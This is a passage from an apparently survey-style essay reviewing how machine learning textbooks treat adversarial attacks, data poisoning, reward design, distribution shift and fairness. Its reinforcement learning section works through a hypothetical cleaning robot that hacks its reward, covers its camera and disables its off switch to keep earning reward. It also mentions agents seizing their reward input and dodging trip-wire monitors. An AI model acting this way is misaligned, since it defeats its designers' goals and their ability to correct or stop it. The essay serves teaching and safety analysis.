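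They also explain that an attack must leave the correct answer unchanged. Painting a yield symbol over the stop sign does not count, because the network would be right to read it as a yield sign. In malware detection, the altered program still has to run and do its damage. The attacker may know everything about the model (a "white-box" attack) or may have to guess at how it works (a "black-box" attack). The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. The one-step method from the textbook is among the attacks that need the least computation, but it makes relatively large changes, which are potentially easier to detect. Slower methods that take many steps can find smaller changes.

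Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot conclude that few strong defences exist against the many known attacks. They would like researchers to build tools that verify a model's behaviour, since ordinary testing only checks the inputs someone thought to try. They also describe poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the training data, but treat it as beyond the article's scope.

Poisoning is a major topic of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), a textbook by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues. The whole book is about robustness, which puts it at the top of the coverage scale. It is for students, researchers and practitioners in computer security and machine learning. Its two main parts cover attacks that corrupt what a system learns and attacks on a system that has finished learning, and it also includes material on privacy. The case studies come from the older tradition that began with spam filters.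 One is about SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' mail. In a "dictionary attack", the spammer sends messages full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to treat them as signs of spam. The filter then blocks so much legitimate mail that people stop using it. One defence is to measure how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and discard those that would lower it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, helped fund Joseph and colleagues' research, as did US government agencies such as the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

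Later teaching material often starts with the harm that adversarial examples could cause. *Adversarial Examples*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, opens with a self-driving car that crashes because it ignores a doctored stop sign, and a knife designed to look like an umbrella to an airport scanner. In an open textbook from Ontario on secure machine learning, *End of Chapter Activities* asks students how to reduce the danger to self-driving cars and what ethical implications attacks on spam filters have, questions that *Deep Learning* does not raise.

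Researchers had not solved the problem by 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared. Chatbot makers were also dealing with a related problem, in which people write prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

### Books for practitioners

Many programmers learned deep learning from more practical books. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, wrote *Deep Learning with Python* (2017), whose concluding chapter discusses the technology's limits. Chollet uses the panda and gibbon example there to warn against assuming that a network understands a picture as a person does, which answers the question that opens section 7.13 of *Deep Learning*. The second edition (2021) added a short note on ethics that mentions a project to judge people's trustworthiness from photographs of their faces, a more pointed example of misuse than the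 stolen credit card.

Aurélien Géron's *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn and TensorFlow* (2017) lists the main challenges of machine learning, all of which concern bad data or a poorly fitting model. Its most useful safety advice concerns systems that keep learning after their release. Bad data can gradually ruin such a system, for example if a sensor breaks or someone tries to manipulate a search engine. Géron tells readers to monitor the system closely and be ready to switch the learning off. The advice is only a few sentences long, but it covers both poisoning and human control, and an engineer could act on it immediately.

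### What the authors said later

Goodfellow was speaking about misuse within a year of the book's publication. His slides for one talk (Goodfellow, 2017) cover machine-written fake reviews, fake news and password guessing, and one slide is headed "AI for geopolitics?". The absence of these subjects from the textbook is therefore weak evidence that he thought them unimportant, though some of the research was too new for a book published in 2016.

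Bengio's views changed much more. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he began to warn publicly that people might lose control of AI systems. That year he also signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2026 he published "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

It would be unfair to assume the textbook shared those worries. In 2016, Goodfellow and colleagues described the networks of the day as smaller than the nervous system of a frog. They expected artificial networks to have fewer neurons than the human brain until at least the 2050s, unless new technologies allowed faster growth. A reader who accepted that estimate would have expected to have decades to prepare. Bengio co-wrote the textbook, and some of the people he asked to resign in 2026 had probably learned the subject from it.

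## Reinforcement learning textbooks and badly specified rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Bishop, and Goodfellow and colleagues, largely left it out, and most of the tasks they teach use training data that include the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a rule that converts events into rewards, and the program has to discover how to collect them. If the rule is wrong, a better algorithm makes the program better at pursuing the wrong goal. Authors in this field therefore have to explain early how to choose rewards, which leads directly to misspecified objectives and the problem of control.

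*Reinforcement Learning* (1998), by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, is the field's standard textbook and gives its advice on rewards in Chapter 3. The last section of the second edition (2018) discusses warnings that AI threatens humanity.

### Agent, reward and return

Sutton and Barto use "agent" for the learner and "environment" for everything the agent interacts with. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns by improving its policy.

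One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. In the 2018 edition it earns 1 for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Searching finds the most cans but drains the battery, so the robot needs to take later rewards into account as well as the next one. It does this by maximising the expected value of the discounted return:

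G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes next, 0.9 if it comes second and about 0.39 if it comes tenth. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

An exercise in both editions shows how easily a designer can choose the wrong reward. A robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. Students have to work out why it shows no improvement. The likely answer is that its total reward is 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favour speed. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze fixes this, because the totals become −10 and −10,000.

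### The warnings in the 1998 edition

Sutton and Barto tell designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they think it should be achieved. A chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earns reward for taking pieces, it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

Sutton and Barto are also careful about details. In their first edition, the can-collecting robot earns a reward of 1 for each can "collected (and confirmed as empty)". Without the words in brackets, the robot could earn reward by taking people's drinks off their desks. The corresponding sentence in the 2018 edition omits those words.

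The 1998 edition also explains why the reward comes from the environment even when a circuit inside the robot computes it. The agent should not be able to decide that it has received a reward as freely as it chooses an action. This is true by definition in the mathematics, but in a real machine designers have to engineer it, and Sutton and Barto's definition doesn't include a method for doing so. Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and that an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it, which researchers often call wireheading.

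The 1998 edition does not discuss safety, misuse or dangers from AI in its preface, section headings, sections 3.1 to 3.4 or Chapter 10, which covers open research problems. Its advice about rewards is meant to help students get a program to work. This was reasonable when one of the field's best results was TD-Gammon, the self-taught backgammon program described in Bishop's introduction. TD-Gammon matched the best earlier programs after about 300,000 games, and it earned reward only for winning, which was exactly what its designer wanted. Games made good demonstrations partly because their rules already define what counts as success.

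### A robot that makes its own work

An office has no such rules. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may create messes so that it can clean them. A small example shows why. Suppose there are three units of dirt on the floor, the robot can collect one unit per time step, and it earns 1 for each. The discount rate is 0.9. If it collects all three units in a row and stops, its return is

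1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

Now suppose that it collects one unit, dumps it back on the floor, and repeats this forever. It earns 1 on every second step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The second policy has almost twice the return but leaves the office dirty. A third policy has an even higher return, about 6.16. Under this policy, the robot collects all three units first, then starts dumping and re-collecting one of them. Someone who watched only the first three steps would think the robot worked perfectly.

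Making the robot more short-sighted doesn't help. With a discount rate of 0.5, the robot gets a return of 1.75 for cleaning and stopping, and about 1.83 for cleaning and then dumping.

The designer could penalize the robot for dumping. Any penalty above 0.9 is enough, because the robot can get a reward of 1 for a dumped unit on the next step at the earliest, and that reward is discounted to 0.9. But the penalty only stops the trick the designer thought of. The robot could tip over a plant pot instead, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can list every such disruption.

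Another repair is to reward the state of the floor instead of the work. Suppose the robot loses 1 at each step for every unit of dirt that its camera detects after it has acted:

| Policy | Earns 1 per unit collected | Loses 1 per unit seen, each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean three units and stop | 2.71 | −2.90 |
| Collect one unit, dump it, repeat | 5.26 | −24.74 |
| Clean three units, then dump and re-collect one | 6.16 | −6.74 |
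| Cover the camera and do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The new rule puts the three cleaning policies in the right order. Unfortunately, covering the camera beats all of them. (Amodei and colleagues' robot closes its eyes for the same reason.)

They also suggest capping the reward, and note that the designer may have to cap the total. A cap of 1 per step changes nothing here, since the dumping robot never earns more than that. With a cap of 3 on the total, the dumping robot earns nothing after its third unit. Its return is then 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561, or about 2.47, which is less than the return from cleaning without dumping. But the designer has to know how much dirt there is to set this cap. In an office with ten units, the robot would have no reward left to earn after three and could leave the other seven on the floor.

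The same arithmetic applies if someone is about to switch off the dumping robot, which would then earn nothing more. If the robot can spend one step disabling the switch, its return is 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74, instead of 0. An algorithm that maximises return will favour disabling the switch if it has learned that this is possible, even though the switch is not part of the reward rule.

### The last chapter of the 2018 edition

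Sutton and Barto (2018), in the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning*, kept the chess advice and added what they call the reward hypothesis. This is the idea that people can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If this is right, some reward rule exists for anything a designer might want. In section 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals", they discuss the difficulty of finding that rule.

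Sutton and Barto write that designers often choose rewards by trial and error, adjusting the reward after seeing what the agent learns. A reward for the real goal may come too rarely for the agent to learn from it. If the designer adds rewards for steps along the way, the agent may never reach the goal. Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward unchanged and give the agent a rough initial estimate of how good each state is. They also recommend shaping, a technique from animal training in which the learner starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones.

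A case study in the previous chapter shows why designers still use substitute rewards. Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. At first they rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. This reward matched exactly what they wanted, but the glider failed to learn. It learned best when they rewarded it at every step for the speed and acceleration of the rising air around it, a reward that the chess advice would have ruled out. After a few hundred simulated flights, it almost never hit the ground.

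In Section 17.4, Sutton and Barto go further and say that the agent's goal should sometimes differ from the designer's. For example, animals cannot directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. Sutton and Barto add that this liking can do harm in environments unlike those of our ancestors. (Later textbooks discuss related cases under the name "inner alignment".) The glider's reward may have the same weakness, because its success in simulated air currents doesn't guarantee that it will work under distribution shift.

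A designer who can't write down a reward can try to infer one from an expert's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The behaviour alone can't identify the expert's reward, because many different rewards fit it. For example, a reward that is the same for every action fits any behaviour. Textbooks on language models later taught a related approach, in which a program learns a reward from people's preferences between answers.

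Section 17.6, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence" (pages 475 to 478), reports warnings that AI poses serious threats "to our societies, even to humanity itself", and discusses a talk from 2000 by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon compared the promise of new knowledge to Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity, and its dangers to Pandora's box. He urged people to see themselves as designers of the future and not just spectators.

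Sutton and Barto cite three writers on the danger of a wrong objective. Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. Wiener, in a 1964 book, retells the story of a monkey's paw that grants wishes literally. They give Bostrom's *Superintelligence* one sentence, saying that he discusses the problem at length in a modern context, and don't explain his arguments about machines far more capable than people. Engineers may find their appeal to experience more persuasive than the monkey's paw. Sutton and Barto write that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has probably seen a system find an unexpected way to get a lot of reward, and that some of these ways could be dangerous.

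Their practical recommendations are fairly conventional:

- Train the agent in a simulator where possible, so that its mistakes do no damage.
- Limit what the agent may do, use policies that avoid large risks, or combine several objectives.
- Design the reward especially carefully if nobody can check the agent's actions or easily interrupt it.
- Adapt the methods that control engineers use for aircraft and chemical plants, where a bad controller can cause a catastrophe.

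They call the last of these one of the most pressing areas for research. They are also fairly optimistic, and write that the hazards are "not completely different" from ones that engineers have already managed successfully.

Sutton and Barto say that control engineers rely on careful models of the system and extensive testing. But they also say that agents need to learn in the real world because some environments are too hard to simulate, especially where the outcome depends on how people behave, as in education and health care. This is a problem for the comparison with control engineering, because the engineers' methods are hardest to apply in those settings. Some control theory does deal with systems that engineers only partly understand, but Sutton and Barto concede that its guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold.

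On the scale of coverage, control gets a section and catastrophic risk gets a passing mention. A search of pages 469 to 478 for "misuse", "malicious", "attack" and "weapon" finds nothing, and the authors write about careless use rather than deliberate harm. They could have used one of the case studies to ask whose goals a reward serves. In that study, Adobe's researchers compared two policies for choosing which offers to show visitors to a bank's website, one trained to get clicks on the current visit and the other to get clicks over many visits. Each policy did best on the measure it was trained for, but neither measure records whether the offers were good for the customers.

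### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a comparison

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out two years before the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook and treated reinforcement learning as a main reason to study accidents. The textbook's reference list includes papers from 2018 but not this one. Amodei and colleagues list five problems: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distribution shift. Sutton and Barto still discuss reward hacking and safe exploration, though not under those names. The robot's trick with the dirt is an example of reward hacking. Safe exploration means learning without doing serious damage on the way, and the paper's example of a failure is a robot that tries putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

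Scalable oversight is the largest gap in their final chapter. The best judge of a clean office might be a person who spends hours inspecting it, but nobody can do that for every training step. The designer has to use a quick check instead, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues propose that the agent learn from a small number of thorough inspections and use them to find out when the quick checks are reliable.

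They also come closer to proposing experiments a student could run. One idea is a trip wire, a weakness the designer deliberately leaves in the system and monitors. If the agent exploits it, the system raises an alarm and stops the agent. They admit that a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it.

### Sutton and Barto since 2018

Sutton's later public statements have a different emphasis from the textbook. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He gave four reasons: no single authority decides for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. In the abstract of his UCLA talk *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton says one can view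 AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. He also opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and prefers decentralised cooperation. In May 2026 he presented his vision of superintelligence to a packed auditorium at MIT, as reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

The argument depends most on the fourth step, which is also the least certain because people decide how much authority and equipment to give a machine. Even if all four steps are right, they predict who will hold power, not whether the outcome will be good. For example, the dumping robot would not behave any better if it had more resources.

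Sutton may still stand by the 2018 chapter, since someone can oppose central control of AI and still want engineers to make each agent safe. He wrote the chapter with Barto, whose public position sounds closer to its tone. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, an IBM interview, Brodsky reports that Barto warns against both hype and fear.

Sutton's technical forecast makes the chapter's concerns more urgent. He expects future AI to learn continually from its own experience, and Patel understands him to mean that it will have no separate training phase. But the 2018 edition warns that designers won't know how well an agent has met their wishes until it has finished learning. An agent that never stops learning could pass every test this month and find the trick with the dirt next month.

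### Later textbooks and courses

By the end of the 2010s, practical textbooks also covered reward design. *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Laura Graesser and Wah Loon Keng, has a short chapter, *Rewards*, on how large and frequent rewards should be and whether an agent could exploit them. The chapter ends with simple guidelines for designers.

*Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), by Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, has a chapter on checking a policy before anyone relies on it. It explains how to estimate the probability of a rare failure, such as a collision between aircraft. Suppose a policy fails once in a million flights. To estimate that rate to within about 10% by plain simulation, an engineer needs around 100 million simulated flights. Importance sampling reduces that number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then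 giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If a situation is simulated at 1,000 times its real frequency, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The chapter also covers how a policy performs when the model behind it is wrong, and how to search for disturbances that make it fail. This is close to the control engineering that Sutton and Barto asked for. Kochenderfer and colleagues later expanded the subject into a separate book, *Algorithms for Validation*. These methods can't correct a designer's wrong idea of failure, however, so a test that counts only collected dirt would still give the dumping robot a perfect score.

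University teaching has also moved on from the advice in Chapter 3. Knox's 2024 lecture for a course at the University of Texas at Austin, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, covers how to find misalignment in a reward and lists three of its sources: shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting. Trial-and-error design is the common practice that Sutton and Barto described. A designer who adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well in tests has learned little about situations outside the tests. Discounting is easy to overlook because it looks like a mathematical convenience, but it can change the goal. Suppose the designer wants as much dirt as possible off the floor. With a discount rate of 0.9, a policy that collects one unit of dirt now still has a higher return than one that collects two units ten steps later, because the later two are worth only about 0.7.

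*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Marcus Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, is the most theoretical of these textbooks and gives safety the most room. It is about an idealised agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. AIXI discards the environments that don't fit what it has observed and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but students can use it to ask what an extremely good learner would do with a given reward.

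Hutter, Quarel and Catt devote a full chapter to the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can. An ordinary robot may behave badly because it has learned poorly, and more data might fix that. AIXI, the idealised agent in their theory, learns about as well as any agent could, so its bad behaviour is more likely to come from the reward itself. AIXI also receives its reward as part of its input. If an action would give it control over that input, AIXI will favour the action whenever it raises the expected reward, regardless of what the designers intended.

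## Data shift, fairness and trustworthiness in textbooks from 2019 to 2023

General machine learning textbooks began to cover harm to society around the end of the 2010s. Most of this coverage grew out of concerns about data, rather than the concern about badly chosen rewards in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Employers, lenders and police forces were already using models to make decisions about people, and a model could treat some of them badly even if nobody had attacked it or lost control of it. The textbooks already contained the mathematics needed to explain this, since a model's average loss can be low even when its loss is high for some people.

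Unfair treatment of a group overlaps with two of the four concerns, though it isn't one of them. It is a robustness problem if the mix of people differs between training and use. It is also a control problem if the designer wanted a model that works for everyone but trained it to do well on average, because the objective was misspecified.

### Distribution shift in *Dive into Deep Learning*

Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) complain in *Dive into Deep Learning* that developers rush to build models without asking where the data came from or what they will do with the outputs. The book is free online with runnable code, and Cambridge University Press printed it in 2023. It covers distribution shift in Chapter 4, before readers build a network with more than one layer.

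The section starts with a hopeless case. Suppose that from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. The pictures look the same as before, so no program could tell from them that anything had changed. A designer therefore has to assume that something stays the same:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | The inputs | How labels depend on inputs | Photos of cats and dogs in training, cartoons in use |
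| Label shift | How common each label is | What the inputs for each label look like | A disease spreads, but its symptoms are the same |
| Concept shift | What the labels mean | Nothing in particular | Americans' names for soft drinks vary by region |

("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.)

*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup, advised by some of the book's authors, that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had samples from patients but struggled to get blood from healthy older men, so it used university students instead. A program could easily tell the two groups apart, but it could do so from differences in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking rather than from the disease. The book says that standard methods were unlikely to fix this and that the startup had wasted a lot of money.

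### Importance weighting

Some covariate shift is easier to correct. Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% on people in group A and 20% on people in group B. The training and test data are 90% A and 10% B, so the average error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

A hospital then uses the model in a town where the two groups are the same size:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The model is no worse for anyone than it was before, but its average error has almost tripled. Importance weighting lets the designer calculate the second figure from the original data. Each example x gets the weight

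β(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where q(x) is its probability in the original data and p(x) is its probability where the model will be used. The weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a person in group A, and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a person in group B. The weighted average on the old data is then

0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% ≈ 11%

The designer can also use the weights in training, so that a mistake on someone in group B counts nine times as much as a mistake on someone in group A.

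Designers rarely know p and q, especially if x is an image or a medical record. Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, using equal numbers of each. For a person in group B, the probability of being new is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. The odds are 5 to 1, so the weight is 5. The method needs inputs from the new town but no labels, which here are diagnoses.

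Large weights make the estimate less reliable. Only 100 of the 1,000 people in the test set are from group B, and they now carry half the total weight, so the standard error rises from about 0.6 to about 2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend capping the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. With a cap of 2, the estimate in this example would be 5% instead of 11%.

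If nobody in the training data is from group B, q is zero, the weight is infinite, and there are no examples to reweight. Zhang and colleagues describe this case in the first chapter of the Cambridge edition, where they ask readers to imagine a skin cancer program trained without any examples of black skin.

Measuring the error rate on a small group takes a lot of data. By the book's calculation, a designer needs about 10,000 test examples in the worst case to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Many popular benchmarks are about that size. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, the designer needs 100,000 examples to estimate that group's error rate as precisely.

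The book's method for label shift improves on Bishop's correction for rare diseases, which required the designer to know the true rate of the disease. Suppose a program flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and half of its training patients were ill. At a new hospital it flags 26% of patients. If p is the share who are really ill,

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, which means p = 20%

The weights are then 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, for ill patients and 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, for healthy ones. With more labels, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. (The book defines the entries in these equations as shares of all predictions. For its equation to hold, each one has to be a share of the examples with a given true label.)

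Zhang and colleagues tell impatient readers they can skip the corrections, since nothing later in the book depends on them. However, the exercises in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, an online version of the section, include programming a covariate shift detector and a corrector. A student who did both would have built a basic safety tool, which is more than most textbook passages on ethics require.

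### From predictions to decisions

A model can also cause the shift. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. If the lender starts approving loans based on footwear, all applicants will soon wear Oxfords without being any more likely to repay.

The online version ends with a discussion of fairness that includes a similar problem in policing. If police send more patrols to neighbourhoods with more recorded crime, they find more crime there, and the model learns from those records. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but 60% of the records come from the first. If police divide their patrols in the same proportion, and find crime in proportion to patrols, 60% of next year's records will also come from the first, so the error never corrects itself. If they instead send 80%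 of patrols to the neighbourhood with the higher prediction, 80% of the records will soon come from there, and the model will appear to perform better.

The book's introduction discusses superintelligence in a section on the success stories of machine learning. Zhang and colleagues write that "we are far from a sentient AI system" that could deliberately manipulate its creators. Their reasons are that engineers build and train AI systems for specific goals, and that no tools exist for general AI that can reason about and improve itself. They find job losses and biased decisions much more pressing than "the potential of malevolent superintelligence to destroy humanity". An apparently earlier version of the *Introduction* also jokes that no AI system is ready to burn its creators' coffee, so the authors were not worried about this.

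This is at least an argument, and Bishop's and Hastie's prefaces contain none on the subject. But it answers a weak version of the worry. Wiener's bottle factory and the robot that dumps dirt are neither sentient nor malevolent. They do harm because someone gave them the wrong goal, so building systems for specific goals doesn't remove the problem. The second reason is better, but it describes the tools of the time and would stop applying as they improved.

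### A chapter on ethics for programmers

The third chapter of Howard and Gugger's (2020) *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, a 621-page book for programmers, is about data ethics. It opens with three ways a model can go wrong: it can have bugs, it can be given unfamiliar data, or it can "work exactly as designed" but serve a purpose Howard and Gugger would much prefer it never served. This last case is a clearer statement of the problem of misuse than anything in *Deep Learning*.

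*Data Ethics* (Thomas, 2020), a draft chapter from March of that year, treats its subject mostly as learning from cases. Rachel Thomas, who co-wrote it, directed a centre for applied data ethics at the University of San Francisco. In Arkansas, a program that decided how much home care disabled people received cut one woman's help by 20 hours a week, and nobody could tell her why. A court case later revealed mistakes in the software. A California database of suspected gang members included 42 babies under the age of one, 28 of them marked as having admitted membership, and had no process for removing anyone. Thomas concludes that people need recourse, a way to find out about errors and get them corrected. She considers human control from the point of view of the person affected, while reinforcement learning textbooks usually discuss it from the designer's.

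Thomas's example of a feedback loop is YouTube's recommendation system, which optimised a metric. People drawn to conspiracy theories watched a lot of videos, so the system recommended more conspiracy theories, which drew in more such viewers. Géron, whose practical textbook was discussed earlier, had led YouTube's video classification team and contributed an example that doesn't involve viewers. The team used a video's channel as a clue to its topic, and the topics of a channel's videos as a clue to the channel's topic, so one misclassified video could spread its wrong label to others. The remedy is to classify each video a second time without using its channel, and to use only those results to classify channels.

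The gravest case is IBM, whose punch-card machines helped Nazi Germany keep track of the people it was murdering. Thomas describes codes for groups of victims and for ways of killing them, and IBM staff who maintained the machines at concentration camps. The machines worked as designed and stayed under human control throughout, which shows that catastrophic harm to whole peoples does not require a runaway machine.

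fastai's *Data Ethics* has sections on recourse, feedback loops, disinformation and four types of bias. Historical bias comes from the world the data describe, measurement bias from recording the wrong thing, representation bias from a sample that leaves people out, and aggregation bias from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. The chapter has much less mathematics than Zhang and colleagues' treatment of data shift. A reader would learn to notice that a group is missing from the data but might not know how to calculate the effect. The later version of the fast.ai course lists data ethics as a *Bonus* lesson, with a recording from 2020, so students could probably finish the course without it.

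### Three definitions of fairness

Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2022) is a mathematical textbook for graduate students. It covers discrimination in the chapter on the fundamentals of prediction, right after decision theory. A later chapter examines datasets, which most textbooks take as given. It discusses the history of benchmarks and the harms that come from data, including stereotyped labels and loss of privacy. In one example, Netflix released film ratings without names for a competition, and researchers identified some of the customers by comparing their ratings with public reviews. The chapter also covers distribution shift. When Recht and others built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original, even though the new set was built by closely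 following the original procedure.

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), by Solon Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, is a whole book on discrimination, and drafts were online for years before MIT Press published it. Its three main criteria are independence, separation and sufficiency. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the bank's model approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't.

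| Criterion | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Share of applicants approved | 74% | 42% |
| Separation | Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| | Approval rate among those who would not | 10% | 10% |
| Sufficiency | Share who repay among those approved | 97% | 86% |
| | Share who would have repaid among those refused | 31% | 7% |

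The model satisfies separation but not independence or sufficiency. If the groups repay at different rates, no useful model can satisfy independence together with either of the other two criteria, and only a perfect model can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. The bank has to choose a criterion, and it can't derive that choice from the data. The same is true of Bishop's loss matrix, though people on different sides of a loan decision are likely to disagree more strongly about a fairness criterion.

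Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also ask when an institution should automate a decision at all. One of their concerns is that the target a model predicts may not match the goal it is meant to serve, for example if a police force wants to predict crime but has data only on arrests. This is the problem of a misspecified objective, which they reach by studying institutions instead of robots. Meeting as many fairness criteria as is mathematically possible would not make such a system legitimate.

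### Safety as an engineering term

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, based his definition of safety on what engineers mean when they call a bridge or a toy safe. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as reducing the risk and epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An outcome is harmful only if its human cost is above some threshold. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle remove, including not knowing the probabilities.

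Suppose two models each appear to harm 1% of patients. The first estimate comes from 100,000 similar patients and the second from 100 patients in a different country. The second model is less safe by Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition, although a designer who looks only at average loss would see no difference between them.

They give several reasons why a low average loss isn't enough. The training data may come from the wrong distribution, and the designer may not know the right one, which rules out importance weighting. Even the right distribution has regions with almost no data, where the prediction depends on the kind of model the designer chose. When Varshney worked on predicting which IBM employees would resign, the data could include someone in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and no similar employees for the model to learn from.

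A low average error is also less reassuring to someone who makes a few predictions than to someone who makes millions. A model with a 1% error rate has an 18% chance of at least one error in its first 20 cases. Finally, the usual loss functions measure how far a prediction is from the right answer, and that distance may have little to do with deaths or injuries.

The paper borrows four strategies from engineering. The first, inherently safe design, removes the hazard, as when an airship designer leaves out hydrogen. In machine learning this can mean using a model simple enough for people to read. The IBM team's readable rules showed that the model relied on a temporary pattern, created by contracts that kept employees of a newly acquired company in their jobs for a fixed period.

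Engineers also build in reserves, such as a beam stronger than its expected load. The equivalent in machine learning is a model that performs acceptably under every distribution the designer thinks plausible. Suppose the error rate is 20% for group B and 2% for group A. If group B could be anywhere from 10% to 50% of the hospital's patients, the designer should plan for an overall error rate of 11%, not 3.8%. Varshney and Alemzadeh also treat fairness as a reserve, and propose that the risk of harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to others. The ratio here is 10, so the model should fail. To work as intended, the rule has to divide each group's losses by the group's size, but their printed formula only adds up the losses. If group B is 10% of patients, it contributes 0.1 × 20%, or 2 points, and group A contributes 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8 points. The ratio is then 1.11, so the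 model passes.

The remaining strategies are to fail safely, as a fuse does, and to add procedures such as audits and warnings. The reject option is one way to fail safely. Varshney and Alemzadeh would also send rare inputs, such as the blood test score of 20, to a person even when the model is confident.

Their definition excludes some harms that Thomas considers important. Thomas discusses a study of more than 2,000 names by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. She found that searches for historically Black names brought up advertisements suggesting a criminal record, which an employer looking up an applicant might believe. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count biased advertisements as a safety issue, because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. A threshold usefully keeps "safety" from covering every annoyance, but applying it to one outcome at a time misses harm that builds up over millions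 of small decisions, as in the YouTube case.

Varshney's textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) builds a course on the definition. Chapter 3 covers safety and comes before the chapters on training a model, so students learn about epistemic uncertainty before they learn to minimise a loss. The book then covers four qualities that Varshney thinks make a system trustworthy: basic performance, reliability, good interaction with people, and a purpose that serves them. Distribution shift, fairness and adversarial robustness each have a chapter under reliability. Another chapter covers value alignment, which here means finding out which of these properties people want and how much of each, close to the ordinary meaning of alignment. For instance, a bank's customers and managers might rank fairness and accuracy differently.

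### Coverage of the four concerns

| Book | Robustness | Misuse | Control | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Section | Passing mention | Passing mention | Passing mention |
| Howard and Gugger | Passing mention | Section | Section | Passing mention |
| Hardt and Recht | Section | Passing mention | No chapter | No chapter |
| Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan | Passing mention | No chapter | Section | No chapter |
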